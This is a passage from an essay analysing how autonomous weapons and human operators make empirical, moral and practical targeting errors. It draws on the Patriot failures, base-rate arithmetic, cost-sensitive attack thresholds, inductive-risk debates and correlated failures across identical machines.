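Someone at army headquarters could reasonably call the Patriot battery's error practical. The army had already made the sound decision that its Patriots should shoot down Scuds, and the battery failed to carry it out, much as a missile with a jammed fin does. But comparing a weapon with a soldier requires looking at the decision about this particular target, which makes the error empirical. It would have been practical if the same clock fault had steered an interceptor off course after a correct decision to fire.

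Dhahran also would not appear in a count of wrongful attacks by Patriot, because the battery did not attack anything. Anyone who judged the system by that count alone would miss its most notorious fatal failure.

### Designers, operators and the weapon itself

The audit also raises the question of who was at fault. Patriot's designers built it to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, and units kept it running for days.

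Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. Army officials corrected the software within days, but they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for that long. They never calculated when the system would stop working, although the data implied that it would after 20 hours, when the shift would reach 50%. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and a restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

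In discussing responsibility for civilian deaths when people and AI work together, Devitt (2022) distinguishes causing a harm from being to blame for it. To be blameworthy, people must understand the situation, be able to intervene and be free to decide. Being badly informed excuses them unless they kept themselves uninformed. By this standard, the Dhahran crew carry little blame for leaving the system on, since nobody had told them the limit. American commanders had declined to attach recorders that could have revealed the drift because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The officials who had the Israeli data and did not do the calculation come closest to what Devitt calls negligence, which is failing to consider probable harm.

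A weapon and its designers can also make different kinds of error when training data is mislabelled. Suppose a drone attacks a tractor because its training images included tractors labelled as launchers. The drone makes an empirical error, whatever the reason for the labels. The person who labelled the images may have mistaken the tractors for launchers, which is also an empirical error, or may have recognised them and pressed the wrong key, which is a slip in execution. Or a supervisor may have told staff to label every large farm vehicle a launcher, to be on the safe side, which is a bad judgment about whom to put at risk. The remedy is more careful labelling in the first case, a better screen layout in the second and a different instruction in the third.

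Data can also lead to errors when every label is correct. Devitt warns that if engineers spend most of their time classifying military targets and little on protected objects, the system will be poor at recognizing the protected objects. If such a system overlooks an ambulance, it makes an empirical error that began with a choice about what mattered. The attack threshold can also contain a hidden value judgment.

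Suppose an operator sends a drone trained on desert images into a snowy town, where it destroys a bus. The drone's error is again empirical. The operator's error depends on what he knew and intended. If he wrongly believed that the drone worked in snow, his error was also empirical, because the drone's reliability affects whether launching it is permissible. If he knew it would misidentify vehicles and launched it anyway, with no aim that could justify the risk, he made a moral error. If he meant to send it to the desert but entered the wrong coordinates, he made a practical error.

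Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, whether commander, programmer or machine. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. In the examples above, someone earlier in the process usually made a mistake that a more careful person would have avoided, so the gap looks smaller than he feared. The gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

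A more common danger may be blaming the wrong person. Devitt expects the public to punish operators after an incident, while those who built the system escape punishment. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who divides unintended civilian harm into genuine accidents, systemic harm that comes from procedures and training, and harm that planners foresee and accept. Crawford argues that armies tend to pass off systemic harm as accidental and to blame a few individuals when something goes badly wrong. The military ethicist George Lucas, quoted on the Blog of the APA, assigns responsibility for morality and legality to the whole system, not only its machine parts. His view is sensible as a warning against blaming the last person to touch the controls, but an investigator still has to find out which part failed.

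An attack that involves more than one error can still be counted once. If a bad label leads a drone to destroy a tractor, that is one wrongful attack, in which the weapon made an empirical error and a designer made some other kind. Attacks by soldiers should be counted the same way, since soldiers also act on maps and intelligence that other people got wrong. Counting designers' mistakes against the weapon, but not briefing mistakes against the soldier, would bias the comparison.

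### Errors, remedies and luck

The three kinds classify errors by where a particular decision-maker goes wrong, whether in the facts, in the verdict or in carrying the verdict out. One event can therefore involve several kinds, as the Zaporizhzhia strike may. One underlying cause can also lead to different kinds of error, since the same clock fault can blind a radar or misdirect an interceptor. Two investigators can classify the same failure differently without contradicting each other if one is asking about the weapon and the other about its operator.

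The kind of error is only a rough guide to the remedy. The error at Dhahran was empirical, but the battery needed a restart more than a better radar. In Zaporizhzhia, better steering would have helped the drone reach the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse the drone's recognition software. They are trying to cause a false negative to prevent an attack that should never have been launched.

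Some attacks avoid wrongful harm only by luck. Suppose a drone mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher, fires at it and misses, and destroys a real launcher it had not detected. The attack was not wrongful, because it harmed nobody it was impermissible to harm, but the drone made an empirical error that could have killed a busload of children. Luck can also hide bad judgment. In the Bakhmut test, each verdict to attack may have been right only because nobody in the area was trying to surrender.

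Lucky attacks, in which the target is misidentified but was permissible to attack anyway, should be recorded as errors but not counted as wrongful attacks. They need recording because the share of misidentified targets that are permissible to attack changes with the surroundings. Suppose a drone misidentifies 10 of the 100 vehicles it attacks. Near the front, 7 of those 10 might be army lorries that it was permissible to attack, leaving 3 wrongful attacks. In a market town, perhaps only 1 of the 10 would be, leaving 9. An army that had counted only wrongful attacks at the front would expect 3 in the town.

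## How sure a system must be before it attacks

When an army moves a drone from the front line to a market town, a larger share of the drone's misidentifications is likely to kill civilians. The army can raise the attack threshold so that the drone attacks only when it is surer of its target, but the drone will then spare more fighters as well as more civilians. The right threshold depends on how well the software tells fighters from civilians, how common fighters are in the town, and how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a fighter go. Engineers can test the software and intelligence officers can estimate the number of fighters, but nobody can measure how much worse one mistake is than the other.

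### Detections and false alarms

Doctors face the same choice. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some patients and misdiagnose some healthy people. If the doctor lowers the cut-off to 20, they will find more patients but also misdiagnose more healthy people.

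Recognition software has the same difficulty because a man with a spade on his shoulder can look much like a man with a rifle. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, plots the trade-off as a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. For a drone looking for fighters, the horizontal axis shows the share of civilians it wrongly flags as fighters (false alarms), and the vertical axis shows the share of fighters it correctly flags (detections).

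Each threshold gives one point on the curve. If the threshold is so high that nobody reaches it, the point is in the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no detections. If the threshold is zero, the software flags everyone and the point is in the top right corner. Random guessing would follow the straight line between the two corners. The curve for useful software rises steeply at first, as the software picks out the obvious fighters, and then flattens as the cases become doubtful. In a medical example from Swets and colleagues, a more lenient threshold raises the share of breast cancers detected from 80% to 95%, but it also raises the share of healthy women wrongly flagged from 20% to 50%.

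Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), makes the same point about laboratory tests of toxic chemicals. Testing more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. A drone can often get better evidence more cheaply by circling for longer, though it may lose the target.

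### Why most of the people flagged can be civilians

Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people in a town, 50 of whom are fighters. The base rate, the share of lawful targets among everything the system observes, is 5%. At a lenient setting, the software detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 10% of civilians. At a strict setting, it detects 60% of fighters and wrongly flags 0.5% of civilians.

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged | People classified correctly |
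|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 95 | 68% | 90% |
| Strict | 30 | about 5 (4.75 on average) | 14% | 97.5% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | none flagged | 95% |

The lenient setting correctly classifies nine in ten fighters and nine in ten civilians, yet most of the people it flags are civilians. There are 19 civilians for every fighter, so the tenth of civilians it wrongly flags outnumber the fighters it correctly flags. If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same setting would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, and only 10% of those flagged would be civilians.

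If software wrongly flags 10% of civilians, the share of civilians among the people it flags can be very different from 10%. Confusing the two rates is called the base-rate fallacy, and it is one reason why the error rates reported from Gaza are hard to interpret. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because software that flagged nobody would be right more often than software at the lenient setting.

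*Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) explains the fallacy with SKYNET, a program that America's National Security Agency (NSA) developed to find couriers in Pakistan. According to leaked NSA slides (*SKYNET*, 2012), analysts started with a few known couriers and scanned about 55 million phone identifiers for similar patterns of use. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, two of the NSA's classifiers wrongly flagged 20% and 43% of other phones, while a third wrongly flagged only 0.18%. But 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 (*Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Popular Science). If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the third classifier would have found 500 of them, and more than 99% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to other people. Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad received a very high score.

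The rates are rough, because the test used only seven pairs of identifiers from known couriers, and provisional, because the analysts later gathered more training data. SKYNET was an intelligence tool rather than a weapon, and outsiders don't know what the agency did with the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed other journalists' accounts of the program.

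The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If a fleet of these drones searched a valley containing 100 armoured vehicles and one bus, it would probably not hit the bus. In a town with one armoured vehicle and 50 buses, it would probably hit the armoured vehicle and about five buses.

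Trumbull suggests flying such drones at night and keeping them at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. Both precautions help without improving the software. Staying away from schools raises the base rate, because the drones encounter fewer buses. Flying at night makes a mistaken attack on a bus less harmful, because the bus is probably empty.

### Deriving the threshold

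Let p be the probability that a target is lawful, Cw the cost of attacking a protected person, and Cm the cost of sparing a lawful target. These costs measure how bad each mistake is, and they need not be in money. If the system attacks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × Cm. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

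(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

Adding p × Cw to both sides gives Cw < p × (Cw + Cm), so the system should attack only if

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

This is a general rule for software that sorts things into two categories. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If attacking a protected person is 20 times as bad as sparing a lawful target, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

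Cm is the difference in outcome between sparing a lawful target and attacking it. It is large for a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, and small for an army cook or a fighter whom soldiers can capture tomorrow. The threshold should therefore vary from target to target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions of the law tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a single threshold. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't require certainty.

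The rarer fighters are, the stronger the evidence must be to reach the threshold. In the town with 50 fighters among 1,000 people, the odds that a randomly chosen person is a fighter are 1 to 19. A threshold of 95.2% means odds of 20 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is a fighter than if they are a civilian. Reaching the threshold therefore takes a ratio of 20 × 19 = 380. If half the people were fighters, a ratio of 20 would be enough. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the severity of each kind of error affect the best decision only in combination, so making fighters rarer has the same effect as making a mistaken attack worse.

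A ratio of 380 is hard to reach. The strict setting flags 60% of fighters and 0.5% of civilians, so a fighter is only 120 times as likely as a civilian to be flagged. If sparing a fighter counts as one unit of harm and killing a civilian counts as 20, attacking everyone flagged causes 1,905 units of harm at the lenient setting and about 115 at the strict setting. Attacking nobody causes 50. An army that accepted these weights should therefore not use either setting in this town.

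A system that is not sure enough to attack could look for more evidence. If what the camera shows is 20 times more likely if the man is a fighter than if he is not, and the same is true of an intercepted phone call, then the two together are 400 times more likely, provided that they are independent. A second drone running the same software adds much less, because it will probably make the same mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing on diverse sources for a similar reason.

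### When the software assumes the wrong base rate

The formula works only if p is accurate, and p can be wrong even when the software recognises people as well as it did in training. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, its probabilities may be right for a place where half the people are fighters, but they will be much too high in the town.

Elkan gives a formula for correcting this, which is easiest to apply using odds. A report of 95.2% means odds of 20 to 1 in the training data, where the two groups were equal in size. In the town, civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, so the correct odds are 20 to 19, or about 51%. A drone with its threshold set at 95.2% would attack some people who were almost as likely to be civilians as fighters. Without the correction, the threshold would have to be 99.7% to have the intended effect.

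The correction assumes that fighters and civilians look the same in the town as they did in the training images. It also requires knowing the base rate, which armies often have to guess. If 2% of the people are fighters rather than 5%, evidence that appeared to justify 95.2% confidence justifies only 89%.

Some classifiers report probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%, even though they rank cases in roughly the right order. Developers can then stop treating the reported number as an accurate probability and find the best cut-off by trying several on cases with known answers. This works well only if the test cases resemble those the weapon will encounter.

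### How accurate software can embody a moral error

Suppose two armies buy the same software, and its probabilities are exactly right. One army attacks anyone who is more than 50% likely to be a fighter, and the other requires 95%. When both see a man who is 60% likely to be a fighter, only the first attacks. The armies agree on how strong the evidence is, but they disagree about how much risk to impose on someone who may be a civilian. If 60% is plainly too low, the first army's attack is a moral error, even if the man turns out to be a fighter.

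If a drone correctly estimates the odds that a man is a fighter, attacks him, and he turns out to be a civilian, his death is hard to classify. Knowing who he was would have saved him, which suggests an empirical error, but better-calibrated software would have attacked him too. The drone treated him as a fighter because someone had set the threshold for attacking too low, and an investigator who recorded only a misidentification would miss that more important cause.

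People can set a threshold without noticing that they are making a moral judgment. When there are two categories, a standard classifier picks the more probable one, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. By the formula, that treats killing a civilian as no worse than sparing a fighter. A developer who leaves the default in place builds that view into the weapon, though few officers would defend it.

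Anyone can also work backwards from a setting to the relative weight it gives each kind of error. In the town, choosing the lenient setting over the strict one kills 15 more fighters and about 90 more civilians. That makes sense only if sparing a fighter is at least six times as bad as killing a civilian. Scurich (2022) makes a similar point about aviation security, where officials' decisions already imply a tolerable trade-off that some of the people affected may not accept.

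### Whether engineers can leave the decision to others

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since the mid-twentieth century. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make moral judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

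The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it. By analogy, engineers would build software that estimates the probability that a man is a fighter, and officers would decide whether, say, 93% is high enough to attack.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, and so must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough. This answer isn't very convincing, because a weather forecaster can be 70% confident of rain without accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

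Douglas has a better answer. She argues that moral judgments also affect the data from which scientists calculate the probabilities. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined slides of rats' livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990. In one group of 50 rats, pathologists found tumours in 20 animals in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The seven experts in the 1990 evaluation disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may expose the public to more of it, while calling them all tumours may lead to expensive and unnecessary regulation. Douglas thinks pathologists who have to choose should consider which of these mistakes is worse.

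The people who label training images for a weapon face similar choices. Suppose they have 100 pictures of men carrying long tubes, and nobody can tell whether the tubes are mortars or drainpipes. If the labellers mark all the men as fighters, the software will later give a high probability that anyone carrying a tube is a fighter, and a low one if they mark them all as civilians. The same 95% threshold will lead to different attacks depending on the labels, and the officer who set it may never learn why. Labellers can avoid part of the problem by recording how many of them chose each answer, so that the software can be trained to give probabilities that reflect their disagreement.

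Jeffrey's division of labour suits decision-support software fairly well, because a person sees the probability before anyone attacks. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person reviewing the probability, so someone has to choose the threshold before launch, for people and situations they have not seen. Devitt and colleagues expect each state to set its own thresholds for action according to its appetite for risk and its political will. If a named official chooses the threshold, others can at least hold that person responsible for it, whereas a setting that a contractor chose years earlier is much harder to question.

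### Pricing lives and fixed limits

Some people will object to assigning Cw and Cm any values. Kant wrote that what has a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, whereas people have a dignity for which there is no equivalent. The formula seems inconsistent with this, because it treats one dead civilian as equal to 20 spared fighters. A defender might reply that it only deals with uncertainty, since nobody knowingly kills a civilian to get at the fighters. But for every 21 attacks made right at the 95.2% threshold, an army should expect to kill 20 fighters and one civilian, even though it doesn't know in advance which person will be the civilian.

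The objector can't demand certainty, because then nobody could fire in war. Every soldier who shoots at a distant figure accepts some chance of killing a civilian. But the objector can reasonably reject letting that chance rise whenever there is more to gain. Research ethics has a rule of this kind. Douglas notes that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong whatever scientists might learn.

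An army could adopt a fixed limit and never attack anyone who is less than 99% likely to be a lawful target. In a single case, this gives the same result as treating a mistaken attack as 99 times as bad as a missed one, so the army still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The two approaches differ when the stakes rise. Suppose a vehicle is probably a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded market, but it may be a civilian lorry. Sparing a launcher is now much worse, so a mistaken attack might be only twice as bad as a missed one instead of 20 times as bad, which would lower the formula's threshold from 95.2% to 67%. The fixed limit stays at 99%. It protects a possible lorry driver from being sacrificed for other people, but it may leave the civilians in the market to die.

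The better argument for a fixed limit is practical. Commanders in battle are often tired and frightened, and may come to see every target as urgent. If they can adjust Cm, they can justify almost any attack. They can't do this with a limit set beforehand that they have no power to change. But a limit on each attack does not cap the total harm. If an army carries out 1,000 attacks that just meet the 99% limit, it should expect about ten to be wrongful, and cheap autonomous weapons may make it easier to carry out that many.

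Devitt and colleagues propose another kind of fixed limit, a "minimally-just" AI that, like Arkin's ethical governor, can only block attacks, which it does when it detects a protected symbol or a sign of surrender. The operator can also refuse to attack, so a protected person or object is in danger only if both fail to recognise it. If the operator misses 10% of protected objects and the machine misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 2%.

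This check trades one kind of error for another, even though it doesn't assign a value to anyone's life. If the operator wrongly takes 5% of lawful targets for protected ones and the machine wrongly takes 10%, the army will spare 14.5% of lawful targets by mistake. An enemy that paints red crosses on its launchers could make that figure much higher, and the army might then be tempted to switch the check off.

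## How the three error rates combine

An attack goes right only if the system gets the relevant facts right, reaches the right verdict and carries it out properly. Let e be the chance of an empirical error, m the chance of a moral error when the facts are right, and p the chance of a practical error when both the facts and the verdict are right. The chance of getting through all three steps is (1 − e)(1 − m)(1 − p), so the chance of at least one error is

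1 − (1 − e)(1 − m)(1 − p)

If each rate is 10%, the total is 27.1%. Adding the rates would give 30%, which is too high because m and p apply only to attacks that have gone right so far. The difference hardly matters for small rates. At 1% each, the total is 2.97% rather than 3%.

The total error rate is at least as high as the largest of the three rates. For example, a weapon that never misidentifies anything and never misses, but makes the wrong moral judgment 20% of the time, has a total error rate of 20%.

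The formula counts all errors, including those that don't lead to a wrongful attack. For example, a drone that mistakes a launcher for a lorry and holds fire has made an empirical error but attacked no one. To give the share of attacks that are wrongful, e, m and p must include only errors that lead to an attack on someone or something it was impermissible to harm.

Errors can also cancel. If a drone's software always counts twice as many civilians as there are, and its limit on civilian deaths is twice as high as it should be, it will make the same decisions as a system with neither error. The formula also doesn't account for differences in harm. A missile that kills one passer-by and a missile that destroys a school each count as one error, and the formula provides no way to decide whether some kinds of error deserve more weight than others.

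Multiplying average rates can mislead as well, because a scene that is hard at one step is often hard at the next. Suppose a drone never errs in open country, but in towns it gets the facts wrong 40% of the time, and when it has them right it still gets the verdict wrong 40% of the time. If half its attacks are in towns, its average rates are 20% and 20%, which would combine to a total of 36%. The true total is 32%, the average of 0% in open country and 64% in towns. An army that knew only the average would also not know that all the errors happen in towns.

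### Danaher's soldier and machine

In John Danaher's hypothetical example, a soldier picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time. Danaher doesn't break these rates down by kind of error. The split below is also hypothetical, chosen to match his totals and his description of the soldier as having sound judgment but being slow and poor at identifying targets.

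| | Empirical | Moral | Practical | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 12% | 2% | 7% | 19.8% |
| Machine | 1.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Machine in a city | 1.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 21.6% |

Some evidence supports treating empirical errors as the soldier's largest category. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. In the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken civilians for combatants. In some others, commanders had decided that the military gain outweighed the harm to civilians, but the analysis doesn't show how many of these decisions were moral errors.

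In the first two rows, the machine makes moral errors more often than the soldier, but its total error rate is only a quarter of the soldier's. It loses this advantage if its moral error rate rises to 20% in a city, where more cases call for judgment. The two have equal total error rates when the machine's moral error rate is about 18%. Perfect sensors and steering would lower the machine's total error rate in the city only from 21.6% to 20%.

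This reversal assumes that the soldier does no worse in the city. If his moral error rate rose from 2% to 5%, his total would be 22.3%, and the machine's would again be slightly lower. A comparison is therefore useful only if both have been measured in the same setting. Danaher's example shows that a machine without moral judgment could be the safer choice, but it does not show that a machine that is safer in one setting will be safer in another.

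### How often each one attacks

A soldier with an error rate of 20% makes about 20 wrongful attacks in 100. A machine with an error rate of 5% makes just as many in 400. The people living nearby are no safer with the machine, even though each of its attacks is a quarter as likely to be wrongful.

With those 20 wrongful attacks, the machine hits 380 lawful targets and the soldier only 80. To hit only 80, the machine would need about 84 attacks, about four of them wrongful. Whether a lower error rate saves lives therefore depends on whether the army hits the same number of targets or carries out more attacks. At the opening of the war with Iran, American forces used faster targeting software to hit a very large number of targets in a day, which suggests that armies may choose more attacks. The extra attacks may also be riskier than the first hundred, since an army will usually start with its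 clearest targets.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how much an error rate depends on its denominator. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, and two of these hit friendly aircraft. Army investigators called this 18% rate unacceptable. But 60 batteries were operating with many friendly aircraft overhead, and a Defense Science Board task force put the number of possible observations in the millions. With two million observations, two shootdowns would be a rate of one in a million.

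Both rates describe the same two shootdowns, but the second would have sounded reassuring before the war. If each of two million observations carries a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, the chance of at least one shootdown is 86%. Scharre connects this to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems where one failure quickly causes the next.

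### Waiting for a better look

The three rates are not separate dials. Lowering one can raise another, and watching a target for longer is a simple example.

A drone has found what looks like a rocket launcher and zooms in on it. At first there is a 10% chance that the vehicle is something else. Watching reduces this to 10% × exp(−t/5) after t minutes, so the chance falls by about 63% every five minutes. But each minute there is also a 1% chance that a bystander comes within range of the blast while staying outside the camera's narrow view. The chance that nobody has come after t minutes is exp(−t/100), so the total chance of error is

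1 − (1 − 0.1 × exp(−t/5)) × exp(−t/100)

| Minutes of watching | Wrong vehicle | Unnoticed bystander | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 3.7 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 9.5% | 10.7% |

The total error rate is lowest after about 3.7 minutes. After ten minutes, the drone has almost certainly identified the vehicle correctly, but an attack is more likely to go wrong than at the start. Failing to detect the bystander may count as an empirical or a practical error, depending on when the decision to attack ended, but the total is the same either way.

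Adding a second, wide-angle camera changes how long the drone should wait. If the camera detects 80% of the people who arrive, and the drone holds fire whenever it detects someone, the chance of an unnoticed bystander falls to 0.2% a minute. The best wait is then about eleven and a half minutes, and the total falls to 3.3%.

Continuing to watch the target after firing also helps. Scharre recounts an American attack on a radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999, in which the crew of an F-15E steered the weapon using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what appeared to be a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing identifiable as a radar. The crew corrected an empirical error because they could still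 steer the weapon when they got their best view, at the end of its flight.

Soldiers under fire can't choose how long to watch a target. Devitt and colleagues contrast raids that follow days or weeks of surveillance with attacks at short notice. Most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen were made at short notice, and so was the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which was meant to defend troops on the ground. These hospitals were on no-strike lists, but planning procedures that rely on such lists may not suit decisions made in minutes.

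### Finer rules and simpler settings

A finer moral rule depends on more facts. A coarse rule might permit an attack on any rocket launcher, so the drone has to get only one fact right. A finer rule might also require that the launcher has rockets left, that its crew is not surrendering, that the house beside it is empty and that no ambulance is nearby, so the drone has to get five facts right.

Assume that the drone gets each fact right 97% of the time, independently, and that any mistake about a fact leads to a wrongful attack. If the coarse rule, which depends on one fact, gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases even when the drone has the facts right, the total error rate is 1 − 0.97 × 0.9, or 12.7%. If the finer rule, which depends on five facts, gives the wrong verdict in only 2% of such cases, the total is 1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.98, or 15.8%. The better rule produces more wrongful attacks because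 the drone is not good enough at detecting the facts it depends on. If the drone gets each fact right 99% of the time, the total is 10.9% for the coarse rule and 6.8% for the finer one. The two rules have the same total error rate when the drone gets each fact right about 97.9% of the time.

The calculation makes the finer rule look worse than it is, since some mistakes would only make the drone hold fire. But it shows how moral errors can become empirical ones. Under the coarse rule, a drone that kills a surrendering crew makes a moral error, because it would have attacked even if it had detected their raised arms. Under the finer rule, the same attack is an empirical error if the drone failed to detect them. An army that reports a falling moral error rate may therefore only have reclassified those errors as empirical.

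Choosing a simpler setting can lower the moral error rate without requiring more facts. Scharre thinks armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some limited situations, such as undersea, where there are no civilians, if they tightly restrict the time and area. If Danaher's machine hunted submarines there and its moral error rate fell almost to zero, its total error rate would be about 2%, compared with 4.9% in the original example and 21.6% in the city, with the same sensors, software and steering. But the army would have to give up most of the jobs it might want such a machine to do. Raising the attack threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since it prevents some wrongful attacks but spares more lawful targets.

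### Why identical machines fail together

Two forces with the same average error rate can make very different numbers of errors on their worst days. An army might carry out 1,000 attacks a day, of which 5% are wrongful on average. If its soldiers' mistakes are independent, the daily number of wrongful attacks stays close to 50. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the number falls between 36 and 64 on about 95 days out of 100.

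Now suppose 1,000 drones replace the soldiers, all running the same software. On one day in twenty, some unusual condition triggers a fault that makes every attack wrongful. The average is still 50 wrongful attacks a day, but the number on any given day is either 0 or 1,000.

Most forces would fall between these extremes. If n attackers each have error rate r, and ρ is the correlation between any two attackers' mistakes, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is √(n × r × (1 − r) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

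| Correlation between mistakes | Average wrongful attacks per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 (all or none) | 50 | 218 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. Soldiers' mistakes are also correlated, but less than those of machines with the same code and training. A hacker who breaks into one such machine can probably break into the rest. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, and that this diversity protects armies against mass failure.

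Someone who cares only about the long-run number of victims might not mind the spread, since the average is the same. If someone is able to stop it, a mass failure may even be easier to correct than a steady 5% error rate, because it is hard to overlook and a single software change can fix every copy. The steady 5% may go unnoticed for years. But a thousand wrongful attacks in one day could start or widen a war, which would add victims that the average leaves out.

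In 2003 people could stop the Patriots, and after the first shootdown the army put its batteries on standby. Even so, a day after the Tornado's crew died, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could halt could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

An army could reduce the spread by using different software in different drones. If it divided the 1,000 drones equally among four programs whose faults were independent, the average would stay at 50 wrongful attacks a day, but the standard deviation would halve to 109. The chance that all four programs failed on the same day would be about one in 160,000. At least one would fail on 18.5% of days, compared with 5% for a single program, but on most of those days only one would fail, causing 250 wrongful attacks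 instead of 1,000.

Another safeguard is an automatic halt. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. American regulators responded with measures including "circuit breakers", which stop trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre points out that war has no referee to stop the fighting, so armies would have to build such limits themselves. For example, if the drones had to stop after 50 attacks in total until a person reviewed the results, a shared fault could cause at most 50 wrongful attacks before the review.

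### When an operator and a machine must both agree

Armies can also require a person to approve each attack. The weapon is then no longer an AWS, but it is the obvious alternative. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to judge such weapons by the reliability of the system alone. A person and a system deciding together can indeed have a very different error rate from either one alone.

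Devitt and colleagues list the eight possible outcomes when either the operator or the machine can block an attack. The shares below use the error rates from the earlier example of a machine that can only block attacks. The operator misses 10% of protected objects and wrongly spares 5% of lawful targets, while the machine misses 20% of protected objects and wrongly spares 10% of lawful targets. Their mistakes are independent. The first four shares are of protected objects, and the last four are of lawful targets.

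| True status | Operator's reading | Machine's reading | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Both block the attack | 72% |
| Protected | Protected | Lawful | Operator blocks the attack | 18% |
| Protected | Lawful | Protected | Machine blocks the attack | 8% |
| Protected | Lawful | Lawful | Wrongful attack | 2% |
| Lawful | Protected | Protected | Both spare the target by mistake | 0.5% |
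| Lawful | Protected | Lawful | Operator spares it by mistake | 4.5% |
| Lawful | Lawful | Protected | Machine spares it by mistake | 9.5% |
| Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Attack on a lawful target | 85.5% |

Adding the machine prevents attacks on 8% of protected objects, but it also blocks attacks on 9.5% of lawful targets, bringing the total spared by mistake to 14.5%. The protection comes from requiring both to agree on an attack. If either could order one alone, they would attack 28% of protected objects.

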